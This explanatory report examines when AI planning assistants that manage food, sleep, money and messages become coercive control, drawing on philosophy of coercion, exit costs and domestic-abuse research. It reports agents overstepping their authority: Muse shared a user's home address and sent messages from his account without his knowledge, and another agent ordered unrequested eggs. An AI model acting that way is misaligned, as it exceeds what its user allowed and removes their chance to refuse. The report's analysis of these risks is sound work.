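# When helpful optimization of a person's daily life becomes coercive control

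## What planning assistants do, and the terms needed to judge them

A planning assistant is an AI system that arranges parts of a person's day and may act on the plan through connected accounts. It can book a dentist appointment, order the week's food, answer email and pay bills. People mostly use one to save time and trouble, and it often does.

Coercive control is a continuing pattern of conduct that makes a person subordinate or dependent and takes away their means of resisting or leaving. Researchers and lawyers use the term mainly for abusive relationships, in which one partner may dictate what the other eats, wears and spends. Software can now manage many of the same things, usually because the user asked it to. It is hard to tell when this stops being help that the user could turn down.

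### Ana and her assistant

Ana, a hypothetical user, has a planning assistant that manages her calendar, food, sleep, spending and messages. Over a few years, her use of it goes through three stages.

- **Stage one: the assistant suggests.** At four in the afternoon it proposes lentil soup for dinner, a 10:30 bedtime and a polite no to Thursday drinks with a friend. If Ana ignores the message, nothing happens.
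- **Stage two: the assistant acts unless she stops it.** It orders the lentils at five, moves money into savings on payday and, an hour after showing her a draft, sends the friend her regrets. Ana can cancel any of this if she looks at her phone in time.
- **Stage three: other people reward her for following the plan, and her life sits inside it.** Her employer pays her $80 for any month in which she follows the plan on at least 25 days. Her health insurer takes $70 off that month's premium on the same terms. The assistant also holds her medical notes, her receipts, three years of messages and the contact details of nearly everyone she knows.

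Whether Ana can practically refuse depends on what happens when she says no or doesn't respond, and this changes from stage to stage. Nobody forbids her anything at any stage, and she can always press cancel or delete the app. The plan might even stay the same and be good for her throughout (she may well sleep better), so we can't use the quality of the advice to decide when she can no longer practically refuse.

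The money doesn't by itself make stage three the answer. Some people could easily do without $150 a month and others could not, and plenty of ordinary discounts are as large. Stage two has a different problem, which is that Ana's friend may already have read the message by the time Ana thinks to object.

### Recommending, nudging and planning

It helps to ask who acts if the person does nothing, and how many areas of life the software covers.

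A recommendation system ranks items for a person by a predicted score, such as the chance of a click. It might put a thriller at the top of Ana's film list, but she watches nothing unless she chooses a film. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters behaviour, forbids nothing, and takes little effort or money to avoid. One example is putting fruit at eye level in a canteen, where again nothing happens until someone reaches for it. Another is enrolling new staff in a pension unless they tick a box. Staff who do nothing are enrolled, but this default settles only one decision, and the employer chose the outcome in advance.

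Planning goes further in both respects, because the assistant may carry out the next step without hearing from Ana, and the steps cover her whole day.

| | If Ana does nothing | What it usually covers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending | Nothing happens | One area, such as films or news |
| Nudging | Either nothing happens, or an option that someone chose in advance takes effect | One decision at a time |
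| Planning | The assistant may take the next step itself | Many areas, where a choice in one affects the rest |

These categories overlap. In stage one Ana's assistant only recommends, but in five areas at once. In stage two it sets dozens of small defaults across most of her day, like the one on the pension form, and resets them every morning to suit her. Whether those still count as nudges depends on how easily she can avoid them.

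Breadth can make an assistant's suggestions more tiresome to refuse. If Ana turns down the 10:30 bedtime, the assistant has to move her breakfast, her first meeting and perhaps the grocery delivery, and it can show her all of these changes before she confirms. A film service has no way to make skipping the thriller so tiresome. Breadth also makes it harder for Ana to get an independent second opinion than for someone who dislikes a film recommendation, because the assistant drafts her messages to the friends she might ask.

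### What it takes to be able to refuse

An exit option is a real chance to decline one instruction, or to leave the whole arrangement, without losing more than one can bear. The cost of refusal is everything a person loses by saying no: penalties, lost benefits, effort, and the gap between what they had and the next best alternative.

A "real chance" in that definition requires that Ana know about an action before it happens, that her no take effect, and that the software register it as a no. The last condition is harder to meet than it sounds. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes agents that would be judged by what happens to the person over time, and it begins with an older adult who misses a dose of medication. Software can send another reminder and a robot can bring the pills, but neither action reveals whether the person forgot, is confused, has side effects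 or has deliberately refused. An assistant that treats every missed step as forgetfulness will keep reminding someone who has already refused.

Ding and colleagues want agents to preserve the user's ability to "choose, refuse, correct, and recover". They accept near-complete delegation for tasks that are routine, low-risk and reversible, which seems right. If Ana can send the lentils back, it matters less that she missed the chance to cancel the order.

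Being able to refuse one instruction is different from being able to leave altogether. In a 30-day month in stage three, Ana can skip the plan on five days for free. The sixth skipped day costs her $150, and the seventh costs nothing more. Leaving costs her $150 every month, or $1,800 a year. She would also have to get her records out and give up whatever this assistant does better than its replacement. The company behind the assistant could truthfully say that Ana is free to ignore any suggestion on almost any day, even as leaving becomes harder for her each year. Leaving can also be easier than refusing, as when a person can delete an app in a minute but had no chance to decline what it did that afternoon.

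Some people could leave and don't want to. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, collected a November 2023 essay for a report on life with AI in 2040. The essay describes an assistant that whispers advice all day. It says users can always switch the assistant off, but that once they are accustomed to its benefits "few will want to do so". That alone is no sign of coercion, since few people want to give up their washing machines either. But if Ana stays, an observer can't tell whether she likes the assistant or whether leaving would do her too much harm. To find out, one has to ask what would happen if she tried to leave, which even sincere satisfaction with the service doesn't show.

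### What assistants can do in December 2026

Products at stages one and two are already on sale. These are agents, which, unlike chatbots, carry out tasks. Bhatia explains in *I've been using an AI agent for a month* (2026) that a chatbot drafts an email, whereas an agent finds the information, writes the email and sends it.

OpenAI's agents, called Dots, run inside ChatGPT and browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that Dots opened to subscribers who pay $20 a month on 2 December; before that, they required a $100 plan. The user gives a Dot a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone. According to *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026), it then works in the background and contacts the user when it needs attention or more detail.

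Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September for adults in the United States. Meta's description of Muse comes close to stage two. Once a person shares a goal, Muse helps draw up a personal plan and "then advances the work on its own", as the company puts it in ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Muse can fill out forms and negotiate for the user, and the goal can be as long as a year of exercise. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August that everyone will have an agent working around the clock on their relationships, health, career, finances, home and hobbies, which is a broader range than Ana's five areas.

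Muse has gained users quickly, with more than 500,000 in its first week, according to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026). By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many of them let Muse run a large part of their day. Muse pays bills and books tables for free, but Zuckerberg expects it to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do, as Bell reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (2026). Meta therefore has a commercial reason both to make Muse good and to make leaving it difficult.

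To measure how well these systems work, OpenAI built a test called LifeVal after asking 3,995 people where they would most like an assistant's help. *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* (杨, 2026) describes tasks such as shopping for groceries within a budget and planning meals for a parent with diabetes, and reports a score of 90.4% on the meal-planning task. The average across all 169 tasks rose from 49.3% for GPT-5.2 to 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026).

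ShellBench, a rival test that the OpenClaw Foundation and several partners launched on 24 November, gives lower numbers. It gives agents a cluttered set of emails, receipts and outdated records, sometimes with malicious instructions planted among them. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the best of twelve models, finished 62.5% of 100 everyday tasks. Across all the models, 15.7% of attempts failed at least one safety check. The clutter may explain part of the gap between the two tests. An assistant that usually gets things right gives Ana little reason to check its work, but stage two is only safe if she does.

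Reporters and early users have begun to describe living with these agents. Eli Tan of the New York Times connected Muse to bank accounts and email and let it handle groceries, meetings and fantasy football lineups for two weeks. At Tan's request, it telephoned a dental insurer, answered a security question, waited on hold and put the call through. *I Gave My Life Over to Meta's A.I. Agent* (Tan, 2026) describes Muse as the most useful AI app Tan had ever used. After a month with a rival agent, Instinct, Bhatia reported being "excited and slightly uncomfortable".

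Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua's *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026) reports that, without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer his home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, sent a message from Robb's account saying "Yep, I'm here!" Robb could have deleted Muse at any time, but he didn't have the notice he needed to refuse a single step, and he could not take back his address once Muse had shared it. In a less serious case, described in Landymore's *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (2026), an agent bought the investor Matt Smith 72 eggs that were not on the shopping list and could not explain why.

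Designers can prevent some of this by making the agent ask first. In July 2025 OpenAI promised that an earlier agent would request permission before "actions of consequence", according to News Sniffer's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers*. The company's workplace agents can still require approval before they send an email or add a calendar entry, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*. But approving forty small actions a day is a chore, and past some point the user might as well do the tasks. Letting people set boundaries in advance is a sensible solution, but it means Ana makes many of her decisions about what to refuse once, on a settings page, before she knows what she will want to refuse.

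Part of stage three exists too. According to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026), Muse and Dots can access a user's emails, logins and calendar, and some agents also report phone notifications. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history within seconds. The user can withdraw access later, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has seen. Turning off memory sharing between Dots and ChatGPT does not automatically delete what the agent already received, although users can ask OpenAI to delete personal information.

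Ana's bonus and cheaper premium are invented, but employers and insurers have paid people for healthy habits for years. The essay from Imagining the Digital Future predicts that employers will go further and supply assistants that quietly encourage staff to work long hours and reject unions. This is a gloomy forecast, but it identifies the employer as another party, besides the user and the software company, with an interest in what the plan contains.

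### Where evidence about refusal comes from

Muse is three months old and Dots are younger, so there is no long record of people trying to stop using them, and this report must rely on evidence from older settings. Research on domestic abuse shows how petty rules about food, sleep, money and friends can together make a person unable to resist or leave. Research on gig work, where software assigns jobs and can block a worker's account, shows what people do when refusing costs them income. The debate over nudging provides tests for whether steering leaves a person free to choose otherwise.

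All of this depends on first distinguishing a choice that is merely expensive from one that is coerced. In the classic account, coercion works through a threat that leaves someone no acceptable alternative. Nobody has threatened Ana, since her employer and insurer have only made her offers.

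## What makes a choice coerced

Most philosophers who write about coercion start from "Coercion", a 1969 essay in which Robert Nozick tried to define exactly when one person coerces another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies his answer to six conditions: (1) the coercer wants to keep someone from doing something; (2) the coercer makes a claim to that person; (3) the claim is that doing it will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive than not doing it; (4) the person believes the claim; (5) the person doesn't do it; and (6) they hold back partly to avoid the consequence.

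Ana's employer seems to meet all six conditions. It wants her to skip the plan no more than five days a month, it has told her that skipping a sixth day will cost her $80, and she believes it. If she turns down Thursday's drinks partly to keep the money, the last two conditions hold as well. But a travel agent who gives tickets only to people who pay also meets all six, and nobody thinks travel agents coerce their customers. Some further condition is needed to distinguish a sale from a robbery.

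### Threats, offers and the baseline

Nozick separated threats from offers by comparing what someone proposes with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A threat would leave the person worse off than the baseline, and an offer would not. On this view, threats can coerce but ordinary offers can't.

The test compares the outcome the person would like less with the baseline. Someone who refuses a robber gets hurt, which doesn't normally happen to people who keep their wallets, so the robber has made a threat. Someone who refuses the travel agent gets no holiday, but they wouldn't normally have had one, so the agent has made an offer. Ana's employer has also made an offer, because if she ignores the plan, she goes without the $80, as she did before the scheme began. Her insurer has made one too, provided that the $70 discount comes off the premium she would have paid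 anyway.

That proviso matters because, if the baseline were simply what people have come to expect, an insurer could turn a threat into an offer by waiting. Suppose the insurer raised every premium by $70 a month in December and announced a $70 discount in January for customers who follow the plan. Measured against last year's premium, Ana loses $70 a month by ignoring the plan, so she faces a threat. By the following winter, everyone expects the higher premium, and the same discount looks like an offer.

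Adding a condition to an old bargain can turn an offer into a threat. In one of Nozick's examples, a drug supplier normally sells an addict a dose for $20, but one day also demands a disagreeable task. Nozick considered this a threat because the addict normally gets the dose for money alone. Ana's employer would be doing something similar if it paid the bonus for three years and then announced that only months with a 10:30 bedtime would count.

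Nozick's best-known example shows that "normal" can mean either what usually happens or what morally ought to happen. A slave owner beats a slave every morning, for no reason. One day the owner promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, which is no beating and no slavery. "Threat" is surely the right description. Where the usual and the moral baselines differ, Nozick used whichever the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral one, while the addict prefers the usual arrangement with the supplier.

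The recipient's preference can't settle every case, although the philosopher Michael Gorr proposed something close to that. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people can want almost anything. Ana would like $80 a month with no conditions. If that wish set the baseline, her employer's conditions would count as a threat, and so would any employer's requirement that people come to work to be paid.

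### What Ana has a right to

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) sets the baseline by what the person ought to have, which often means what they have a right to. On his account, a proposal is coercive only if refusing it would leave the person worse off than that baseline and they have no reasonable choice except to give in. A wrongful but trivial threat is therefore not coercive, because the person can reasonably refuse.

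By this test, the bonus is harmless if Ana's employer already pays her a fair wage and owes her nothing more. Withholding the $80 would then wrong nobody, however badly she needs it. But suppose the software company tells her that it will erase her medical notes if she cancels. If she has a right to a copy of those notes, the company has threatened her. Whether it has also coerced her depends on facts such as whether her doctor keeps the same records.

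A student handout, *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), explains the baselines that Wertheimer considered, using the example of a man who offers to save a drowning swimmer for $10,000. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what would otherwise happen, since the swimmer would drown. If the man has a duty to rescue, it is a threat to withhold what he owes. Wertheimer also discussed a third baseline, how the proposal feels to the person who receives it, which software designers can strongly influence. An assistant could show Ana $80 on the first of the month and cross it out after her sixth skipped day, or it could show nothing and pay her at the end. The money is the same either way, but only the first design is likely to feel like a fine.

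The main objection to Wertheimer's approach is that people must settle the moral question before they can call anything coercive. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, makes this objection about low-paid work. People argue about whether such work is coerced because they think coercion counts against it. If they must first agree on what the worker has a right to, they will have decided whether the wage is wrong before they can call it coercive, and "at that point who would care?" Kiener, in *Coercion*, notes that critics of moralised accounts also count a police officer's threat to "drop the gun or I will shoot" as coercion, even though the officer acts legitimately.

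Defenders of Wertheimer's approach can reply that "Sleep with me or I will fire you" seems coercive and "do your job or I will fire you" does not, and that the obvious difference is that only the second employer has a right to make the demand. It is also hard to say where coercion stops without some idea of rights. *Are Markets Coercive?* shares Zimmerman's worry about building the verdict into the definition, but rejects the opposite idea that every enforced right to keep something from others is coercive, which would mean that a person who keeps both kidneys coerces the patient who needs one.

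Zimmerman tries to explain coercion without appealing to rights, by asking how the person came to need the offer. In Zimmerman's main example, the owner of an island factory kidnaps a worker, leaves the worker on the beach, and returns the next day to offer a bad job as the alternative to starving. A second factory owner, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, makes the same offer. Zimmerman thinks both exploit the worker but only the kidnapper coerces, because only the kidnapper keeps the worker from the better jobs on the mainland. On this account, an offer is coercive when the person making it actively prevents the other from being in a feasible situation that they would strongly prefer.

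This test is useful for software. If the company behind Ana's assistant blocks her from exporting her records and then offers her a loyalty discount, it resembles the kidnapper. If a rival charges her a high price to rebuild those records, it resembles the second owner. A company that blocks exports to protect users from thieves is a less clear case. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors who each bring a serious charge and then offer a plea bargain. One believes the charge will lead to a conviction, and the other brings it only to frighten the defendant into a deal. Zimmerman's intuition is that only the second coerces, which suggests that the company's reason for blocking exports matters, even though Ana can't see that reason and is equally stuck in either case.

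Joel Feinberg, another philosopher of law, held that an offer could be coercive even if the person making it had not caused the need. In his example, a millionaire will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the child's mother, who is poor, has sex with him. Feinberg called the offer coercive because refusing has an unacceptable consequence. Yet the offer also gives her an option she lacked before, so he concluded that an offer could coerce someone and add to their freedom at the same time.

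Zimmerman's question about who blocked the alternatives seems the most useful of these for judging a company's conduct. Feinberg's is closer to Ana's problem, which is whether she can bear the consequences of saying no. Wertheimer thought the conditions for "coercion" vary by setting, so there may be no single verdict. For example, pressure too weak to excuse a crime might still void a contract.

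### Having enough to choose from

All these tests apply to one proposal at a time. Ana's assistant makes dozens of small proposals a day, and together they could make a person's life very narrow even if none of them is a threat.

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) describes an autonomous person as partly the author of their own life. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists Raz's three conditions for this: suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, which mainly means freedom from coercion and manipulation.

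Raz used two invented people to explain the range of options a person needs to be autonomous. The man in the pit can neither climb out nor call for help. He has enough food and is in no pain, but he can decide only things like when to eat or whether to scratch his ear. The hounded woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Her decisions are extremely important and take all her strength and ingenuity, but every one of them is about staying alive. Neither person is autonomous, because the man has only trivial choices and the woman has only desperate ones. An adequate range has to include large decisions, small ones and a fair spread in between.

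Raz's man in the pit, who has only trivial choices, shows why counting options is not enough. If an assistant decides which friends Ana sees and what work she applies for, her situation has started to resemble his, even if she can choose among nine soups, three bedtimes and two ways of declining a drink, and the assistant's makers could say that she makes more choices than ever. She might be content, as people who have adapted to an arrangement often are, but her contentment doesn't settle the matter because Raz's question is about what she could do.

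In stage two, Ana also has a problem somewhat like the hounded woman's, though the stakes are far lower. She has to keep watching her phone, and the more of the day she spends catching the assistant's mistakes, the less she has left for anything else.

Raz left fairly open how wide a range of options is adequate. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall argues for a more demanding standard, the best range, but adds that there is no plausible case for providing everyone with either the best range or an adequate one. Wall also thinks that some people need access to morally bad options for their range to be adequate, which Raz denied. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* likewise argues that Raz goes too far in claiming that bad options don't matter. On Raz's view, Ana might lose little that matters if an assistant quietly removed every unwise evening from her calendar, provided that enough good evenings remained.

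Ana still has an adequate range of options by Raz's standard, even at stage three, since she can change jobs, move house or take up the cello. But his standard applies to a whole life, so someone might meet it and still be unable to refuse one particular company.

### Power that nobody uses

On the accounts so far, no one can object until the company has done something to Ana, or at least proposed to. Philip Pettit, the best-known living defender of the republican theory of freedom, thinks this is too late. "Republican" here refers to ancient Rome, where the opposite of a free person was a slave. For Pettit, domination means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they use it.

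A slave with a kind master is still unfree. The slave might eat, travel and marry as they please because the master never objects, but everything they do still depends on the master's permission. Pettit (2026) writes in *Domination and Subordination* that in Roman thought the slave remained the model of unfreedom "no matter how much latitude their master chose to give them".

The argument has force because a sensible slave in this position would flatter the master, avoid risky topics and watch for changes of mood. But a master could be so reliably kind that none of this was necessary. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the rival view that freedom is the absence of interference, reply that what matters is the chance of interference. On their view, an ordinary master is dangerous because masters usually interfere sooner or later, while a master who certainly never will takes away very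 little freedom.

It is hard to imagine a person being this reliable, and harder to imagine it of a company. Ana's assistant may serve her well for three years and then get a new owner, a new model or a sales target. If it can already spend her money and write to her friends, a new owner gets those powers immediately. So in practice, Pettit's theory and the theory of likely interference give similar advice about software, even though they disagree about the perfectly kind master.

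A good plan does not answer Pettit's objection either. According to *Review of Philip Pettit's Republicanism* (2018), Pettit objects only to "arbitrary" interference, and interference that tracks the interests of the people subject to it is not arbitrary. Ana's plan seems to track her interests, since she sleeps better. But if the company could stop serving her interests and she couldn't prevent it, her better sleep shows only that the company has used its power well so far. A real check would be something like a rule that no change to the plan takes effect until she approves it, or a regulator who can punish a company for breaking that rule. At stage one she already has a simple check, because she can ignore the message. At stage two the company can act before she does, so it has more power over her even if it never misuses that power.

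The main objection to Pettit is that unchecked power is everywhere. Any strong neighbour could knock Ana down. Thomas Simpson went further, arguing that a large enough group of citizens could always band together against one person. The law can't rule this out, since it works only if enough people go along with it. If the mere ability to interfere takes away freedom, nobody has ever been free, and the theory can't distinguish a slave from anyone else.

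Lovett and Pettit (2019) reject Simpson's argument in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. Republicans can reply that a crowd that has never organised itself isn't an agent with power over anyone, and that a neighbour who would go to prison for hitting Ana does not have unchecked power over her. Pettit's *On the People's Terms* (2012) also sets a modest standard for protection, which is enough when people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Niko Kolodny shares many republican sympathies but doubts that freedom from domination should have the role Pettit gives it in deciding what the state owes its citizens.

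Frank Lovett's own theory, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), seems to offer the best reply here. Lovett counts people as dominated only to the extent that they depend on the relationship, and he measures dependence by how much they would lose by leaving. This rules out most everyday cases. A café owner can put any item on the menu and charge any price, but the customers can go next door. If they couldn't leave, the same power could count as domination.

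### Why an unused exit matters

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of leaving in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with a firm or an organisation can exit, by taking their custom or membership elsewhere, or use voice, by complaining and trying to change it. Customers who can easily switch often don't bother to complain. But when people can't leave at all, nobody has much reason to listen to them. Being able to leave gives weight to what people say, even if they never mention leaving and never go.

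In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), Susan Moller Okin argued that the partner with worse prospects outside a marriage has less say within it, on matters from money to who does the housework. Many wives had given up earnings and experience to raise children, so both partners knew that a divorce would leave the wife much poorer than her husband. This gives the husband more say even if neither threatens a divorce, and a couple might stay together happily for fifty years on terms that one of them mostly set.

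The law used to make this imbalance worse. *The Price of Exit* (2022) describes how family law strictly limited the ability to leave a marriage and accepted that, as a consequence, women would have little voice within it. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that when the law gave a husband everything his wife earned and also compelled her to live with him, there was some ground for regarding everything she did as done under coercion.

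One could criticize Okin's argument for giving money too much weight, since women also stay in marriages for their children's sake or because they fear violence. Her basic point still holds if a woman's prospects outside the marriage include the effects on her children and the risk of violence.

A husband loses a great deal if his wife leaves, but a company with ten million users will lose little if Ana does. Being able to leave gives her a voice only if many other people could leave for the same reason. Hirschman also saw that the customers who care most about quality may be the first to go, which deprives the organisation of its most effective critics. If richer users can leave an assistant and poorer ones can't, the company may hear fewer complaints as the service gets worse for those who remain.

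*Exit Left* (Taylor, 2016) brings exit into republican thought and discusses both the family and the market. The idea fits Pettit's theory well, because a company that would lose users by abusing its power has a reason not to abuse it. But a right to leave isn't enough protection on its own. Ana shouldn't have to give up her assistant to stop it from writing to her friends. *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (Fagan, 2006) criticises political theorists who rely on this right to protect members of cultural groups.

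Leaving always costs something, and it would be silly to blame a company for all of it. Brian Barry's *Culture and Equality* (2001), which is mostly about religious and cultural groups, distinguishes three kinds of exit cost:

- Intrinsic costs come from no longer belonging. A Catholic who leaves the Church loses its sacraments, and no law could change that.
- Associative costs come from other people using their own freedom, as when former fellow believers no longer want to be friends.
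- External costs are those that the group has no right to impose, such as an employer in the congregation firing someone for leaving it. Barry thought that the state should act against these.

For Ana, an intrinsic cost would be losing the assistant's skill with lentil recipes. If her friends organise everything through the same service and forget to invite her once she has left, that cost is associative. A cut in her ordinary wages for cancelling would be external. The bonus is harder to classify, because that depends on whether an employer may legitimately pay people for how they run their evenings. Barry's distinction therefore needs a view about rights, as Wertheimer's test does. It is more useful for deciding who should pay to reduce a cost than for deciding whether someone can bear it.

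### What refusing costs

To find that out, one can put figures on the four parts of the cost of refusal and add them up:

cost of refusal = penalty + lost benefit + effort + gap to the next best alternative

A penalty is something extra a person has to pay or suffer, such as a cancellation fee. A lost benefit is a reward that stops. Effort is the money or time it takes to refuse. The gap is how much worse the best remaining option is than the service, leaving out the rewards because they are already counted as lost benefits. Zimmerman borrows an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt to show why the gap matters. A seller who raises a price hasn't coerced a buyer who can still get the goods more cheaply elsewhere.

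Marcus and Rosa are two invented users who have the same assistant as Ana and the same $80 bonus and $70 discount. Both want to switch to a rival. The cancellation fee is $60, or $5 a month over the first year. Each would also pay a helper $240 to move records and reconnect accounts, which adds $20 a month. The rival does equally good work but charges $25 a month more. Including the lost rewards, leaving would cost each of them $200 a month for a year.

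| Monthly amounts in the first year | Marcus | Rosa |
|---|---|---|
| Money available if they stay, rewards included | $9,000 | $2,350 |
| Rent, food, medicine and other essentials | $5,000 | $2,250 |
| Left over if they stay | $4,000 | $100 |
| Penalty | $5 | $5 |
| Lost benefit | $150 | $150 |
| Effort | $20 | $20 |
| Gap to the next best alternative | $25 | $25 |
| Total cost of leaving | $200 | $200 |
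| Left over if they leave | $3,800 | $100 short |

Marcus can leave and will hardly notice the cost, but Rosa would have to miss part of the rent or go without medicine to leave. The price is about 2% of his money and 9% of hers, but whether they can afford it depends on how much they have left after essentials. If Rosa's essentials cost only $1,900, she would have $450 left over and could afford to leave, even though the price would still be 9% of her money.

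The same is true of single instructions. Marcus can treat the $150 he loses on a sixth skipped day as the price of a good night out. Rosa accepted the same terms but has only $100 to spare, so for her the plan is close to compulsory on 25 days a month. A nudge is supposed to be easy and cheap to avoid, but whether this one is cheap depends on how much money the person can spare.

Zimmerman says that a threat coerces only if giving in is better for the person than refusing by more than some threshold, and admits that nobody can place that threshold precisely. If someone demands $199 and threatens to throw ink on a $200 blazer otherwise, it is hard to say whether the threat is coercive. Serena Olsaretti's account, which Kiener summarises, gives a firmer standard, which is whether the alternative is unacceptable according to an objective list of needs. The table uses a rough version of that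 standard, with essentials as the line. People will disagree about what is essential, and savings matter too. With $600 in the bank, Rosa could cover the shortfall for six months, which might be long enough to find a better-paid job. Some losses can't sensibly be priced. If the assistant held the only copy of Marcus's medical history, he might find it harder to leave than Rosa would.

None of this shows that anyone has coerced Rosa. Before the rewards began, she had $2,200 to cover $2,250 of essentials, so the scheme made her better off. By Nozick's usual baseline, she received two offers. Wertheimer would ask whether her employer already owed her a higher wage, and Zimmerman whether it had kept her from better jobs. Feinberg might call the offers coercive whatever the employer had done. All four could still accept the arithmetic showing that she can't afford to leave.

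It would help Rosa if her employer and insurer gave her the same $150 with no conditions. Leaving would then cost her $50 a month, and she would still have $50 to spare. Since she already follows the plan every month, this would cost them no more than they pay her now. Abolishing the rewards would also make leaving cheaper, but she would be $50 short even if she stayed.

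## Coercive control in domestic abuse: how rules for daily life entrap

Rosa can work out the consequences of leaving because her employer and insurer have told her their terms. People in abusive relationships often can't, since the partner who makes the rules also sets the penalties and can change both without notice. *Defining Coercive Control in Law* (Wiener, 2024) quotes a survivor whose partner gave her a sense of "here are my rules", though she couldn't see what they were. She was soon "walking on eggshells".

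The best-known account of such relationships is *Coercive Control: How Men Entrap Women in Personal Life* (2007) by Evan Stark, an American sociologist and forensic social worker who helped found an early shelter for abused women. Stark argued that much partner abuse is a crime against liberty, closer to kidnapping than to a series of assaults. Unlike a kidnapper, who has to lock a door, an abusive partner may let a woman go to work and to the shops while deciding what she wears there, how long she stays and what she spends. This is micro-regulation, the use of rules and checks on everyday matters such as food, sleep, dress, spending and contacts.

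Stark objected to treating abuse as separate incidents, most of which look minor on their own. Stark and Hester (2019), in the review article *Coercive Control*, describe research on policing in Northumberland, in northern England, where more than 96% of calls about domestic abuse offences led to no conviction or punishment. Officers treated every complaint as new, so a man was no more likely to face a penalty after his fiftieth offence than after his first.

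Stark used "coercion" more narrowly than the philosophers do, to mean force or threats that compel or prevent a particular response. "Control" covers deprivation, exploitation and commands, which secure obedience less directly. Stark wrote that together they produce a "condition of unfreedom" that the victim experiences as entrapment.

### How the rules take hold

Control can look like care at first. Maggie (not her real name), a survivor, had a boyfriend who went through her phone, blocked her friends and told her what to wear. In the Crown Prosecution Service's *Rise in coercive control charges marks a decade of progress*, she recalls thinking that he "was just looking out for me".

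Couples make decisions for each other all the time, so it isn't obvious when a decision becomes a rule. *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, uses a test from the College of Policing. In an abusive relationship, the dominant partner's decisions can become rules, with consequences for the other person if they break them. Prosecutors don't have to prove that any consequences followed, partly because the fear of them is just as powerful.

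The rules can be strange. A police officer told Wiener about a colleague who went to interview a woman about a rape and noticed a dog bowl on the kitchen floor, but no sign of a dog. The woman explained that she ate her supper from the bowl. At every meal, a rule like this reminds her of her partner's power. Many rules are more ordinary, and a woman who complains that her partner has opinions about what she eats for lunch may struggle to make anyone see the problem.

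A partner who wants to enforce a rule about lunch needs a way to check that it is followed. *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023), the Home Office's guidance for police and other services, lists tracking a victim's location, demanding their passwords and making them account for their time. It also mentions changing the heating remotely through an internet-connected thermostat. Survivors told Wiener that their partners timed them on the toilet. Monitoring makes threats more believable, because the victim expects to be found out.

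Punishments need not involve hitting anyone. In one case study from the Home Office guidance, which changes names and sometimes merges cases, Ewa has often needed a wheelchair since a car accident. When she doesn't do the housework to her partner Piotr's standard, he hides her medication or takes the wheelchair to work with him as "punishment". Later he offers to help with her care in return for sex. She relies on the wheelchair to leave the house, so taking it also makes it harder for her to escape the next punishment. Controlling partners use rewards too. The CPS guidance describes suspects who give presents for good behaviour and say that the rules are in the victim's best interests.

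Isolation removes the people who might tell a victim that the rules are absurd. Maggie's boyfriend, using the false name Luke, also abused a woman the CPS calls Sophia. He cut her off from her family and objected to male friends she had known for years. He had been so supportive at first that she felt guilty, and because he was charming in public, she found it hard to confide in anyone. With nobody else to consult, a victim may come to accept the abuser's view of her.

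Controlling money works in a similar way. In another of the Home Office's cases, Andrew controls the household budget and gives his partner Simone nothing to spend. She can't pay for her son's school trips, and presumably couldn't pay for a taxi or a deposit on a flat either. When she asks for money to buy her son trainers, Andrew breaks her jaw.

Eventually the partner may hardly need to give orders. In a case that Stark and Hester describe, the victim stopped wearing make-up or doing her hair to avoid triggering her partner's jealousy. Another survivor told Wiener that she had "got the measure" of her partner and could adapt things to appease him and keep the children safe. To an outsider, this looks like a woman making her own choices. Wiener argues that police officers often assume victims are free to decide between violent incidents, and so conclude that a trapped victim has chosen to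 stay.

These steps don't always come in this order. Some happen together, or so gradually that the victim doesn't notice a pattern.

### Fear and violence

An adviser to survivors told Wiener about a client whose husband strangled her almost to death with a bathroom towel on their honeymoon. He was never violent towards her again in the following six years, but whenever things grew tense, he fetched a towel and put it on the table, and she gave in.

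Wiener uses this story to explain how violence supports control. One attack can make years of later threats believable, even unspoken ones. Police who looked only for assaults would find one in six years and might conclude that the marriage had improved.

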